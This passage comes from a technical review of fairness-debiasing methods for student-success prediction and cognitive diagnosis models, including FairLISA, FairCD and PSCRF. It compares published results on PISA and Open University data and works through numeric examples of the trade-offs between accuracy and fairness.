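Different base rates account for only part of the remaining gaps. When the researchers dropped some low-scoring Black, Hispanic and Native American students to equalise the base rates, the false negative rates still differed by 11 points. Of the five established debiasing methods they compared, only those that used race for each new prediction could bring the gaps close to zero, and the one that came closest lost considerable accuracy.

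Using race at prediction can mean setting a separate cutoff for each group, which may close one gap and open another. If a developer equalises recall by lowering the cutoff for one group and raising it for the other, the lower cutoff adds students with lower predicted probabilities, so a larger share of that group's positive predictions turn out wrong. The higher cutoff does the reverse, so a gap in precision may open. In *Evaluation of Fairness Trade-offs in Predicting Student Success* (2020), Lee and Kizilcec found gender and racial bias on two of three fairness measures in a model built from university records, and adjusted the model after training to show the trade-offs.

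### Better group statistics, worse-targeted support

A reduced gap also doesn't show which students a model selects. Stinar and Bosch (2022), in *Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models*, used data on more than five million students to predict who would pass the Texas state tests. They applied four debiasing methods to three kinds of model and measured fairness using four definitions. On average, fairness improved by 22 percent.

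This average means little, because debiasing left the models with almost no predictive power. Their AUCs were already poor before debiasing, at between 0.579 and 0.623. Afterwards, none of the twelve combinations exceeded 0.528, and seven were worse than random guessing. Reweighting, the most successful method for the random forest, cut the gap in predicted pass rates from 62 points to 11 but left the model with an AUC of 0.522. With logistic regression, three of the four methods more than doubled the original 11-point gap. One of these, equalized-odds post-processing, gave an AUC of 0.384. Random changes to predictions should push an AUC towards 0.5 rather than below it, so a figure this low on such a large dataset suggests a fault in the procedure.

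Stinar and Bosch focused mainly on how the methods changed individual records. Each record had at most one demographic label, so a student could not appear as both female and Asian. The disparate impact remover changed some students' label from "Female" to "Asian". The two post-processing methods changed predictions of passing or failing to make error rates more equal. They concluded that such methods overgeneralise groups, so students who need support may not get it and others may get support they don't need. Stinar and Bosch did not count how many students this would affect.

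In an invented example, a school tutors students whom a model predicts will fail. Groups A and B each have 100 students, 20 of whom would fail without help. The model identifies 16 of these students in group A but only 8 in group B. To equalise recall at 60 percent, a debiasing method withdraws tutoring from a random quarter of the tutored students in group A and offers it to a random third of the untutored students in group B.

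| | Group A: tutored | Of whom would fail | Group B: tutored | Of whom would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| After | 15 | 12 | 40 | 12 |

The gap in recall falls from 40 points to zero. But the school still reaches only 24 of the 40 students who would fail, and it now needs 55 places instead of 30. Four students in group A who needed help lose it, and 26 in group B get help they didn't need. If the model ranked group B's students well, the school could lower the cutoff for that group and reach the students at greatest risk first. With an AUC close to 0.5, as in Texas, taking the next students on the list would be little better than choosing at random.

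Colleges that buy prediction software are especially exposed to this problem because they usually cannot change the model, only adjust its outputs. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six such adjustments on 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing them. Two of them favoured groups that were already doing well, because they used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. The fairness figures on a college's dashboard can then converge while the errors that students experience stay the same or get worse, which is what the title refers to.

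McConvey and colleagues describe two composite students, based on fieldwork and patterns in their data, to show what these errors mean for an adviser. The model flags one, a nineteen-year-old who is coping well, largely because of her postcode, her funding and her being the first in her family to attend college. It does not flag the other, an international student who is struggling in his third language, because international students had high completion rates in the past. Each fairness adjustment moves students like these on or off the adviser's list. The study used the researchers' own model and simulated a vendor's restrictions at a single college, so commercial systems may behave differently.

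Mitigation does less damage when the model already predicts well. Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025), in *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, predicted whether 25,690 Open University students would pass their courses. Their logistic regression had an AUC of 0.83. Reweighting, deleting the attribute and the disparate impact remover mostly kept balanced accuracy near 0.78, with small gaps in true positive rates. Calibrated equalized-odds post-processing, one of the methods that failed in Texas, lowered accuracy and left much larger gaps for age, disability and neighbourhood deprivation. The before-and-after comparisons show the best method for each attribute, chosen from the same results, so they probably somewhat overstate how well mitigation would work for new students.

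### A penalty covering four attributes

When a fairness penalty covers several attributes at once, it can reduce one gap and widen another. In *Fair Prediction of Students' Summative Performance Changes Using Online Learning Behavior Data*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2024) used records from Math Nation, an American platform for school mathematics. The logs covered 14,252 students, but the researchers modelled only 4,834 after excluding those with missing data. They used learning behaviour, earlier results and demographic attributes to predict whether a student was at risk of a poor change in performance between one state mathematics exam and a later one.

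The measure of fairness here is treatment equality, which requires the ratio of false positives to false negatives to be the same in each group. Suppose the false positive rate is 0.4 and the false negative rate 0.2 in one group, while in another they are 0.2 and 0.4. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, so the model leans towards false positives in the first group and false negatives in the second. The criterion does not limit the number of errors, so two groups would satisfy it even if one had rates of 0.4 and 0.2 and the other had rates of 0.04 and 0.02.

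The penalty adds up how far the treatment-equality score for each pair of groups is from 1. The published formula for this score multiplies the two groups' ratios, but comparing them requires dividing one by the other. In the example above, multiplying gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, a perfect score for two very unequal groups. This may be only a printing error, because the reported scores are all below 1, while the model's overall error rates imply a product of about 8. This suggests that the researchers divided the ratios when they calculated the scores.

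These are the scores for logistic regression, where 1 is perfectly fair:

| Penalty weight (λ) | Gender | Free school lunch | Minority status | Hispanic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.947 | 0.511 | 0.500 | 0.647 | 0.651 |
| 0.001 | 0.668 | 0.333 | 0.778 | 0.667 | 0.612 |
| 0.01 | 0.669 | 0.594 | 0.865 | 0.689 | 0.704 |
| 0.05 | 0.696 | 0.625 | 0.615 | 0.711 | 0.662 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.615 | 0.691 | 0.963 | 0.693 |

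With λ = 0.1, the average fairness score across attributes rose from 0.651 to 0.693, but the score for gender fell from 0.947 to 0.500. The model had been nearly fair to boys and girls, but it became as unequal between them as the original had been between minority students and others. The AUC fell from 0.789 to 0.758. Because the average can rise even when the score for one attribute falls sharply, a developer should also set a minimum for each attribute.

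The scores also rise and fall irregularly as λ increases, although a higher λ should generally make the model fairer if the penalty works as intended. A very small penalty gave a worse average than no penalty, and the best average came at λ = 0.01 rather than at the highest setting. This suggests that much of the variation is noise. An ordinary neural network with no penalty averaged 0.951, far above any of the penalised models, but its accuracy was 69.8 percent, compared with 73.8 percent for the unpenalised logistic regression.

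In the same study, the effect of demographic inputs on accuracy depended heavily on the model. Adding all four attributes raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 67.4 to 73.8 percent, but raised that of a random forest only from 66.7 to 67.1 percent. A finding about whether such attributes matter may therefore hold for only one kind of model.

An adjustable adversary can be just as hard to control. Hinkenhuis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System*, built a model of Open University students with a setting that ran from 0 (only performance matters) to 1 (only hiding four demographic attributes matters). In one version, moving the setting from 0 to 1 changed the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.921 to 0.922. The gap in equalized odds widened slightly, from 0.132 to 0.163.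 No version showed a statistically significant change in equalized odds. The researchers suggest that the performance objective dominated training, or that the signal from the setting was too weak. A small loss of accuracy after adversarial training can therefore mean that the adversary had no effect.

### Fairness gains that disappeared for new students

A penalty that clearly works in validation can still fail for new students. In *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation*, Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) used recordings of 57 people in ordinary classes. Their model used facial images and smartwatch measurements of heart rate and movement to estimate a student's attention every second on a scale from 1 to 5. Expert raters supplied the correct values. The model's average error was 0.283, not much better than the 0.312 from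 always predicting the average of the training data.

The penalty was λ times the gap between the average errors for men and women. To stop people with many recordings from dominating, the researchers calculated each person's average error, then averaged those within each gender. They used 39 people for training, 9 for validation and 9 for the final test. They tried several values of λ, ruled out any that raised the validation error by more than 0.02, and among the rest preferred those that reduced the gap most consistently over ten training runs. This led to λ = 0.7 for gender and λ = 0.8 for a separate model that penalized gaps between four age groups.

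| Gap in average error | Validation: no penalty | Validation: penalty | Test: no penalty | Test: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Age | 0.105 | 0.093 | 0.126 | 0.150 |

On the validation data, the penalty removed three-quarters of the gender gap and raised the average error only from 0.289 to 0.292. On the test data, however, both the gender gap and the age gap grew, so a developer who checked only the validation data would have reported a clear success. The researchers then repeated the experiment with ten new divisions of the same people. The penalty reduced the gender gap on the validation data in six of them and on the test data in three. It reduced the age gap on the validation data in nine and on the test data in two.

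The experiment shows that a smaller gender gap in validation did not predict a smaller gap for new people. It does not prove that the penalty makes such models less fair, because the gap in the test varied by about 0.016 between training runs, more than the average increase of 0.007.

The dataset has more than 75,000 ten-second training samples, but they come from only 39 people. Samples from the same person resemble each other more than they resemble samples from a new student. The validation and test sets each had three men and one person from the oldest age group. If one of the three men is hard to assess, perhaps because he often covers his face, the model's errors on him alone can create a gender gap. A setting that happens to suit him will then seem to make the model fairer to men in general.

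Trying many values of λ makes the problem worse. Suppose five settings all leave a true gap of 0.05, and each measured gap has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The smallest of the five measured gaps will be about 0.027 on average. A developer who chooses that setting will believe it has nearly halved the gap, though all five are equally unfair. In practice every setting is measured on the same people, so the errors are correlated and the apparent improvement is usually smaller. Choosing among several debiasing methods, or setting group cutoffs on the test data, carries the same risk.

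A safer procedure is to divide the students many times, keeping each student's data together, and to choose λ by its average effect across the divisions. If the average effect is no larger than its variation between divisions, there is no good evidence for using a penalty. The final step is to test the chosen model and an unpenalised model on students whose data were not used in the earlier steps.

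However, no procedure can make up for having too few people. If individual students' average errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, a comparison of three men with six women has a standard error of about 0.035, nearly twice the gender gap of 0.020 that the penalty was supposed to reduce. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would require about 50 men and 50 women in the validation set alone.

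## Adversarial filtering of estimated proficiency

In cognitive diagnosis, teachers and platforms use the estimated proficiency directly, so a debiasing method that changes the estimate changes the assessment. *FairLISA* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a filter that alters each student's estimated proficiency to remove all information about a sensitive attribute. Unlike most adversarial methods, it also learns from students whose attribute is unknown, which is useful because many people keep such information private. The paper cites a survey in which only 14 percent of teenage users made their full social media profiles visible.

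### The objective

A diagnosis model first estimates a student's proficiency θ, which is one number in the simplest models and a list of numbers in others. The filter, a small neural network, turns θ into a new estimate θ̂. The adversary, or discriminator, receives θ̂ and outputs a probability D_s for each possible value s of the attribute S.

The goal is zero mutual information between θ̂ and S. Mutual information measures how much knowing θ̂ reduces our uncertainty about S. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

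$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\,\log_2 p(s)$$

For two groups of equal size, the entropy is 1 bit. If everyone belongs to the same group, it is 0.

If 80 percent of the students with a certain θ̂ are wealthy, the best a discriminator can do is to give each of them a probability of 0.8 of being wealthy. With an optimal discriminator D*, which always outputs the true shares, the mutual information is

$$I(\hat\theta, S) = H(S) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 D^*_S(\hat\theta)\right]$$

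Here D*_S is the probability that the discriminator gives to the student's actual group. Calculating this average requires knowing every student's group.

The next step removes that requirement. Among students with the same θ̂, a share D*_s belongs to group s, because those shares are exactly what the optimal discriminator outputs. We can therefore replace each student's logarithm with its average over the possible groups, weighted by the shares. That average is minus the entropy of the discriminator's output, so

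$$I(\hat\theta, S) = H(S) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(D^*(\hat\theta))\right]$$

Suppose half the students are wealthy and half are poor, and θ̂ is either high or low. Wealthy students make up 80 percent of those with a high θ̂, and poor students make up 80 percent of those with a low θ̂. The optimal discriminator then assigns a probability of 0.8 to the correct group for 80 percent of students and 0.2 for the rest. The first formula gives a mutual information of 1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.28 bits. In the second formula, the output is split 0.8 to 0.2 for every student, so its entropy is 0.72 bits, and subtracting this from 1 bit also gives 0.28. If the best possible output were 0.5 for everyone, the entropy would be 1 bit and the mutual information would be zero.

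### Training the filter

With l students whose attribute is known and n whose attribute is not, the two formulas become two losses for the filter:

$$L_{\text{known}} = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i} \log D_{s_i}(\hat\theta_i), \qquad L_{\text{unknown}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_s D_s(\hat\theta_i)\,\log D_s(\hat\theta_i)$$

Lowering the first makes the discriminator give less probability to a student's actual group. Lowering the second makes it less certain about students whose group nobody has recorded. The filter also has to keep the estimate useful for predicting answers, so it minimises

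$$L_F = \lambda_1 L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{known}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{unknown}}$$

The discriminator minimises −L_known, so it learns only from students with a known attribute. Training alternates between the two networks instead of using gradient reversal, updating one on ten batches while the other stays fixed. With λ₃ = 0, the method reduces to ComFair, an earlier adversarial method that ignores students without a recorded attribute.

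The derivation assumes an optimal discriminator, but if few students have a recorded attribute, the trained discriminator may be far from optimal. Its predictions may then be uncertain because it has learned little, even though the group can still be predicted from θ̂. The method also assumes that filtered proficiency has the same distribution among students with and without a recorded attribute. This assumption would fail if, for example, poor families were less willing to report their income.

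Unequal group sizes cause another problem. If 90 percent of students belong to one group and θ̂ contains no information about group membership, an optimal discriminator outputs 0.9 and 0.1 for every student. But L_unknown is lowest when the outputs are 0.5 and 0.5, so while the discriminator is fixed, training pushes the filter to move students' estimates past the point where θ̂ is uninformative.

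### Results on PISA 2015

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested the method on film recommendations and on PISA 2015, with 403,609 students, 183 exercises and about 11.5 million answers. They used four attributes: gender, whether the student's country or region belongs to the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), whether a parent was educated beyond primary school, and whether the family owns a home. The diagnosis models were item response theory (IRT), a version of IRT with several proficiencies per student (MIRT), and a neural network.

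After training, they froze the filter and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict each attribute from θ̂. The table shows the attacker's AUC for each attribute and the diagnosis model's accuracy at predicting answers.

| Model and method | OECD | Gender | Parents' education | Home ownership | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRT, no filter | 0.586 | 0.519 | 0.593 | 0.557 | 69.3% |
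| IRT, ComFair | 0.566 | 0.518 | 0.586 | 0.552 | 68.3% |
| IRT, FairLISA | 0.541 | 0.516 | 0.549 | 0.528 | 69.2% |
| MIRT, no filter | 0.627 | 0.535 | 0.633 | 0.583 | 71.5% |
| MIRT, ComFair | 0.573 | 0.523 | 0.581 | 0.562 | 71.4% |
| MIRT, FairLISA | 0.554 | 0.515 | 0.573 | 0.543 | 71.5% |
| Neural, no filter | 0.631 | 0.534 | 0.633 | 0.581 | 74.9% |
| Neural, ComFair | 0.579 | 0.530 | 0.580 | 0.561 | 72.5% |
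| Neural, FairLISA with FairGo | 0.562 | 0.519 | 0.570 | 0.551 | 73.1% |

The last row combines FairLISA with FairGo, another adversarial method. The published attacker results for FairLISA alone are identical to four decimal places for the neural network and MIRT, so one set is probably a copying error.

FairLISA lowered accuracy by no more than 0.1 points with IRT and MIRT, but by 1.9 points with the neural network. The test set contained about 2.3 million answers, so sampling error cannot explain a loss of that size. The network's AUC for predicting answers fell less, from 0.811 to 0.804. Even with the filter, the network was more accurate than IRT or MIRT without it.

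The attackers still did better than guessing. They also had the same design as the discriminator, so another kind of classifier might recover more.

In a separate test with the neural network, the researchers hid the attribute for 20, 40, 60, 80 or 95 percent of the training students. The filters removed less information about the attribute as this share grew. At 95 percent, several of the older methods were hardly better than no filter, while FairLISA was still 8 percent better than FairGNN, a method that guesses the missing attributes. The researchers report only the attackers' AUC at these five levels, not the accuracy of the diagnosis. They also do not state what share of attributes was missing in the main results, so it is unclear how much the filter reduces accuracy when most attributes are unknown.

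The study also reports smaller gaps between groups in average predicted score and in average error (predicted minus actual score). The researchers call the second measure equal opportunity, a term Hardt and colleagues use for equal true positive rates. The two gaps cannot both be zero if the groups' average actual scores differ. Given the 17-point gap between poor and wealthy students in PISA, for example, equal average predictions would produce average errors that differ by 17 points. The reduction in both gaps suggests that the unfiltered models had exaggerated the differences between groups and that the filter removed some of the exaggeration.

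### Equal distributions and a mastery cutoff

Zero mutual information requires θ̂ to have the same distribution in every group, not just the same average, even if the groups' true proficiency differs.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 students. Proficiency is normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 0 in group A and −0.5 in group B. The estimates before filtering are perfectly accurate. Students have mastered the material if their proficiency is above 0, as it is for 500 students in group A and 309 in group B.

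After perfect filtering, the share of students labelled as having mastered the material must be the same in both groups, but this requirement does not determine the size of that share. The table shows three possibilities, assuming the filter keeps students in the right order within each group.

| Share labelled as masters in both groups | Group A: masters labelled as non-masters | Group B: non-masters labelled as masters |
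|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 191 |
| 40% | 99 | 93 |
| 31% | 191 | 0 |

The mislabelled students are those closest to the cutoff. In the middle row, they are group A students with a true proficiency between 0 and 0.25, and group B students between −0.25 and 0. In all three rows, the two groups' error rates add up to 19 percentage points, the minimum that Zhao and Gordon's bound allows.

If the school gives remedial teaching to everyone labelled as a non-master, then in the middle row 93 of the 691 group B students who need it do not get it. Everyone in group A who needs it gets it, along with 99 students who don't need it. With a common rate of 50 percent, 191 students in group B who need the teaching do not get it. A filter meant to protect the disadvantaged group can therefore take teaching away from it. If the school instead used the labels to admit students to an advanced course, the same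 errors would favour group B.

The gap in the example is close to the gaps in the models' PISA estimates. If proficiency were a single normally distributed score, a gap of half a standard deviation would give an attacker an AUC of 0.64, about the same as the 0.63 for OECD membership and parents' education with MIRT. FairLISA's 0.554 for OECD membership would correspond to a gap of about 0.19 standard deviations, which would mean the filter closed roughly 60 percent of the gap. Closing 60 percent of the example's gap by moving both groups equally would still mislabel about 60 students in group A and 55 in group B.

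Such errors can leave a model's accuracy at predicting answers unchanged. In the middle row, a group A student with a true proficiency of 0.25 and a group B student with −0.25 both receive an estimate of 0. On a question with a difficulty of −1, the IRT formula gives them true chances of 78 and 68 percent of answering correctly, while the filtered model predicts 73 percent for both. All these figures are above 50 percent, so the model predicts a correct answer for both students with or without the filter, and its accuracy stays the same. FairLISA's tiny losses in accuracy with IRT and MIRT are therefore weak evidence that the filter left the diagnoses intact.

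### When part of the gap is bias

Defenders of filtering can reply that nobody observes true proficiency, so the measured gap may come partly from biased exercises, such as questions that are harder in translation or that assume familiarity with life in a rich country. If bias caused the whole gap, the two groups would have the same true distribution, and raising group B's estimates by half a standard deviation would correct them all.

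In the example, suppose biased exercises cause half the measured gap. Group B's true average is then −0.25, and 401 of its students have mastered the material. The unfiltered estimates label only 309 of the group's students as masters, 92 too few. A filter that gives group B the same distribution as group A labels 500 as masters, 99 too many. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the filter improves the labels only when bias causes more than about half of the gap. Like other debiasing methods, the filter provides no evidence about how much of the gap bias causes.

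Even if the gap reflects unequal opportunity, raising a student's estimate does not teach the missing material, and a platform that raises it will stop offering the exercises that could help. The argument from unequal opportunity is stronger in admissions, since a student who reached the same level with worse teaching may go on to learn faster. But a college can take that into account openly when it sets its cutoffs, as Darlington proposed.

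Some researchers in cognitive diagnosis share the concern about removing too much. Wang and colleagues describe a path-specific causal method whose developers argued that sensitive attributes can also provide valuable information, and that a model should eliminate only the shortcuts. OECD membership is a good example because PISA exists partly to compare education systems. Perfectly filtered estimates could not show that students in one group of countries know more than students in another.

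### FairCD's two kinds of proficiency

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and improving fairness in cognitive diagnosis*, found that several well-known diagnosis models usually gave unfair results, and that the pattern of unfairness varied between models. Their framework, FairCD, divides each student's proficiency into a biased part and a fair part, and uses only the fair part as the diagnosis. It trains the two parts on separate tasks designed to be orthogonal, so that the fair part is independent of the sensitive attribute. The researchers report that the framework was effective on PISA data.

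Calling the two parts "biased" and "fair" implies that whatever depends on the attribute is bias. In the simplest split, the biased part is the group's average and the fair part is the student's distance from it. If group A averages 0 and group B averages −0.5, a student at either average has a fair part of 0, although the group A student knows more. Comparing fair parts therefore ranks students only against their own group, as the US Employment Service once did with job applicants. FairCD learns a more flexible split, but if its fair part is independent of the attribute, that part must also have the same distribution in every group, so the mastery example applies to FairCD as well.

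"Orthogonal" can also mean merely uncorrelated, which is weaker than independent. If two groups have the same average score but one is more spread out, group and score are uncorrelated, yet an extreme score is still evidence of the student's group. A test of FairCD should therefore measure how well a flexible attacker can predict group from score, as well as the correlation between them.

### More evidence, inferred groups and counterfactual graphs

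In *Towards Accurate and Fair Cognitive Diagnosis via Monotonic Data Augmentation*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of sparse data in the records of an online mathematics platform for junior high schools. Compared with students in a second region, students in a disadvantaged region had answered fewer questions, and the models predicted their answers less accurately.

The CMCD method creates artificial students by copying a real student's record and reversing one answer. If the original answer was wrong, the copy has one more correct answer and should not receive a lower proficiency than the real student. If it was right, the copy should not receive a higher one. Whenever the model breaks either rule, training penalises it by the square of the difference between the two proficiencies. The method never uses the sensitive attribute.

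The researchers did measure fairness, as the difference between the two regions in how well the model predicts answers. These are the results for accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy without CMCD | Accuracy with CMCD | Regional gap without CMCD | Regional gap with CMCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRT | 75.1% | 77.2% | 5.8 points | 3.4 points |
| MIRT | 75.7% | 76.7% | 4.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Neural network | 74.8% | 74.9% | 5.4 points | 5.0 points |

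With IRT and MIRT, accuracy rose and the gap narrowed by more than a third. The neural network's results hardly changed, and its gap did not shrink by a statistically significant amount. The researchers think the network already handles sparse data better. By comparison, adding a demographic parity penalty to IRT gave 74.9 percent accuracy and a gap of 5.9 points, though that penalty targets a different kind of gap.

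CMCD can reduce errors for disadvantaged students without hiding that they need more teaching, because it is not designed to make the regions' proficiencies equal. However, the evidence on fairness comes from one platform, since students in the study's second dataset were grouped by whether they had more or fewer than 50 answers, and number of answers is not a sensitive attribute.

*Fair Personalized Learner Modeling Without Sensitive Attributes* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where a platform has no attribute data. Yu and colleagues explain that the method, FairWISA, uses a min-max objective to infer substitute attributes and then retrains the diagnosis model to remove unfairness between the inferred groups. Their survey gives no fairness or accuracy measurements for it. The inferred groups may not match any real social group, and checking whether they do requires the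 real attributes of at least some students. If the groups mostly separated strong students from weak ones, making the model treat them alike would remove the differences in proficiency it is supposed to measure.

FACD, a model from January 2026, adds information about students' backgrounds to the diagnosis. It links each student to similar or connected students in a graph, then creates counterfactual versions in which the sensitive attribute of the student or the neighbours is different. The model is trained to represent the student's background in the same way in every version. It combines this representation with a proficiency estimated from the student's answers.

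In tests on PISA 2015, FACD had the smallest gaps in prediction error and in equalized odds with all four diagnosis models, and its overall accuracy was the best or close to it. Simply adding the background features to the models lowered their AUC by 0.4 to 0.7 points. But the comparison included only the original models, versions with the added features and versions with a fairness penalty, so it does not show whether FACD is better than FairLISA or FairCD. FACD also requires only the background representation to stay the same when the attribute changes. If biased exercises lower a group's scores, that bias can still enter the diagnosis through the students' answers.

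## PISA 2015: a fairness penalty, an adversary and a causal method compared

A fully successful adversarial filter gives every group the same distribution of estimated proficiency, even if the groups know different amounts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Path-Specific Causal Reasoning for Fairness-aware Cognitive Diagnosis* that family wealth should not directly affect a student's estimate, but that the learning conditions that often come with wealth, such as having books at home, are useful information. Their method, PSCRF, is meant to remove only the direct influence and keep that information. They tested it against a fairness penalty and an adversary trained on the same data, so the study also compares those two with each other.

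### The data and the measure of fairness

The data are from PISA 2015 and comprise 249,727 answers from 8,485 students in Australia and 143,314 answers from 5,777 students in Brazil. The Australian data contain 184 exercises, the same number as PISA's science test, according to Geske's University of Latvia lecture slides, *OECD PISA 2015 datu struktūra*. The full science test takes six hours and each student sat one hour of it, which is consistent with the average of 29 answers per student in Australia and 25 in Brazil. Zhang and colleagues used 70 percent of the data for training. If they split each student's answers, as is usual in cognitive diagnosis, the models trained on only about 20 answers per student.

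The study covers 58 percent of the Australian sample and 25 percent of the Brazilian one, based on the full sample sizes of 14,530 and 23,141 students reported in OECD's *Scaling PISA data* (2017), a chapter of the PISA technical report. Zhang and colleagues excluded students with fewer than ten answers, but each student received about 30 science questions, so this can hardly explain why three-quarters of the Brazilians are missing. Gaps in the background questionnaire are a more likely reason. If so, the results may not hold for students who left parts of it blank.

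The study used two sensitive attributes, one at a time: PISA's index of economic, social and cultural status (the status index) and the father's level of education. For each attribute, the researchers divided students into disadvantaged, middle and advantaged groups. They used four diagnosis models: IRT, MIRT, a neural network called NCD, and KaNCD, a version of NCD designed for concepts that few exercises cover. The four models, two countries and two attributes make 16 combinations.

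A positive case is a correct answer, so the true positive rate is the share of a group's correct answers that the model predicted. The equal-opportunity gap is the standard deviation of the three groups' rates. When the rates are evenly spaced, the gap is about 0.41 times the difference between the highest and the lowest. For NCD in Australia, for example, a gap of 0.0425 means that the true positive rate was 10.4 percentage points higher for advantaged students than for disadvantaged ones.

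### The penalty and the adversary

The penalty adds the equal-opportunity gap to the training loss. The adversary follows a 2019 design by Avishek Bose and William Hamilton. The table shows the results for one pairing (NCD, Australia, status index) and the averages over all 16.

| Version | NCD, Australia: gap | NCD, Australia: AUC | 16 pairings: average gap | 16 pairings: average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
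| Untreated | 0.0425 | 0.7868 | 0.0495 | 0.7874 |
| Given the attribute as an input | 0.0857 | 0.7911 | 0.0787 | 0.7968 |
| Penalty | 0.0331 | 0.7863 | 0.0295 | 0.7861 |
| Adversary | 0.0528 | 0.7801 | 0.0488 | 0.7853 |
| PSCRF | 0.0029 | 0.7997 | 0.0169 | 0.7947 |

The penalty left a smaller gap than the adversary in 15 of the 16 pairings. The exception was NCD in Brazil with the status index, where the gap was 0.0522 with the penalty and 0.0506 with the adversary. The penalty reduced the untreated model's gap in all 16 pairings, by 40 percent on average. The adversary narrowed it in 9 and widened it in 7, and its average effect was close to zero.

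Neither the adversary nor the penalty was clearly better on AUC. The adversary had the higher AUC in 9 of the 16 pairings and the penalty in 7, but the difference was less than 0.003 in 12 pairings. The other four differences, of 0.005 to 0.007, all favoured the penalty.

For the two neural models, the study also reports the degree of agreement, which measures how often the student with the higher estimate for a concept also does better on exercises about it. This is closer than AUC to what a teacher needs. For NCD on the Australian data with the status index, the adversary lowered agreement from 0.625 to 0.572, while the penalty left it unchanged. The adversary lowered AUC by less than 0.01, so a developer who looked only at AUC would have missed most of the loss in accuracy. With KaNCD, however, the adversary slightly improved agreement in all four pairings.

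Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty did better because it uses the group labels to optimise the same measure they used to judge it. The adversary is meant to hide the attribute instead, but it probably failed at that too. If the estimates had contained no information about status, the models would have predicted correct answers equally often for poor and wealthy students. Because poor students answer fewer questions correctly, the models would then probably have recognised a larger share of poor students' correct answers than of wealthy students'. But the adversarial models recognised a smaller share in every pairing.

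Unlike the FairLISA study, this study did not train a new classifier to measure how much information about the attribute remained. It also reports only one strength of each method, not how the results change as λ rises, and gives no variation between training runs. The 16 pairings overlap heavily because the same students and untreated models appear under both attributes. The evidence therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that a developer who wants equal true positive rates in a diagnosis model should try a penalty on those rates before an adversary.

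### Two paths from family status to the estimate

PSCRF starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In this graph, family status affects estimated proficiency along two paths. One goes through U_d, a list of numbers that the model calculates from status alone, and PSCRF is meant to block it. The other goes through U_f, which the model calculates from status together with what it has learned about the individual student. This path is supposed to carry the useful information. The model mixes the two lists into an estimate:

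$$\theta = \sigma\big((1-\alpha)\,U_f + \alpha\,U_d\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets the weight of the direct path.

To measure the direct influence, PSCRF makes a second estimate, θ*, for an imaginary student. This student has the real student's status in U_d, but U_f comes from the average student with the average status. Whatever distinguishes one student's θ* from another's should therefore come from the direct path. The final estimate subtracts a share β of it:

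$$\theta_d = \sigma(\theta - \beta\,\theta^*)$$

Suppose a wealthy and a poor student both have a U_f of 0.7 for some concept, while U_d is 0.8 for the wealthy student and 0.3 for the poor one. With α = 0.2, θ is 0.673 for the wealthy student and 0.650 for the poor one, a difference of 0.022. If the average U_f is 0.5, θ* is 0.636 and 0.613. With β = 0.4, the subtraction leaves 0.418 and 0.405, a difference of 0.013, so about two-fifths of the direct influence is gone. (The last step, applying σ, compresses all differences between students, including real ones.)

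These values of α and β are close to the averages that PSCRF learned with IRT in Australia, which were 0.20 and 0.40. In the causal derivation, β is 1, so all of θ* is subtracted. But the model learns β during training, partly from how well θ_d predicts answers, and this favors a low β because status helps to predict answers.

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

| Loss | What it rewards | Purpose | Weight |
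|---|---|---|---|
| L_ce | Predicting answers from U_f, U_d, θ and θ_d | Accuracy | 1.0 |
| L_cls | Predicting household features, such as the number of books, from U_f | Keeping useful information | 0.1 |
| L_rev | Predicting the student's real status from U_d and a counterfactual status from U_f | Moving status out of U_f and into U_d | 0.5 |
| L_cons | Similar average predictions for the three groups from θ_d, and different ones from U_d | Equalising the groups | 1.0 |

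The household features are targets that U_f has to predict, not inputs, so U_f has to carry information about them. Status is an input, so PSCRF, unlike a penalty or an adversary, needs the status of every student it diagnoses. Yu and colleagues caution that collecting such attributes can be ethically problematic.

A stricter causal approach allows a model to use only information that the sensitive attribute does not influence. It is based on a standard called *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a prediction would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) tested this approach on several datasets. Performance dropped severely when models predicted school results with gender as the sensitive attribute, especially in mathematics, but it hardly changed on Open University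 data with disability as the attribute.

Applied to family wealth, the strict approach would make diagnosis impossible. Wealth affects schooling, schooling affects what students know, and what they know affects their answers, so the model could not use the answers. Anyone who wants a causal standard of fairness in diagnosis must therefore decide which paths are acceptable, as Zhang and colleagues do. However, the two paths in their graph run through quantities inside the model, and the graph does not separately represent the path through schooling and knowledge, by which wealth mainly affects test results. Whether the list named "diagnosis-related" contains only diagnostic signal also depends on the losses.

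### Which parts of PSCRF close the gap

Zhang and colleagues retrained PSCRF with some of its losses removed, using IRT, the Australian data and the status index.

| Version | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated IRT | 0.0338 | 0.7979 |
| IRT given status | 0.0604 | 0.8080 |
| IRT with the penalty | 0.0110 | 0.7961 |
| PSCRF, L_ce only | 0.0545 | 0.8089 |
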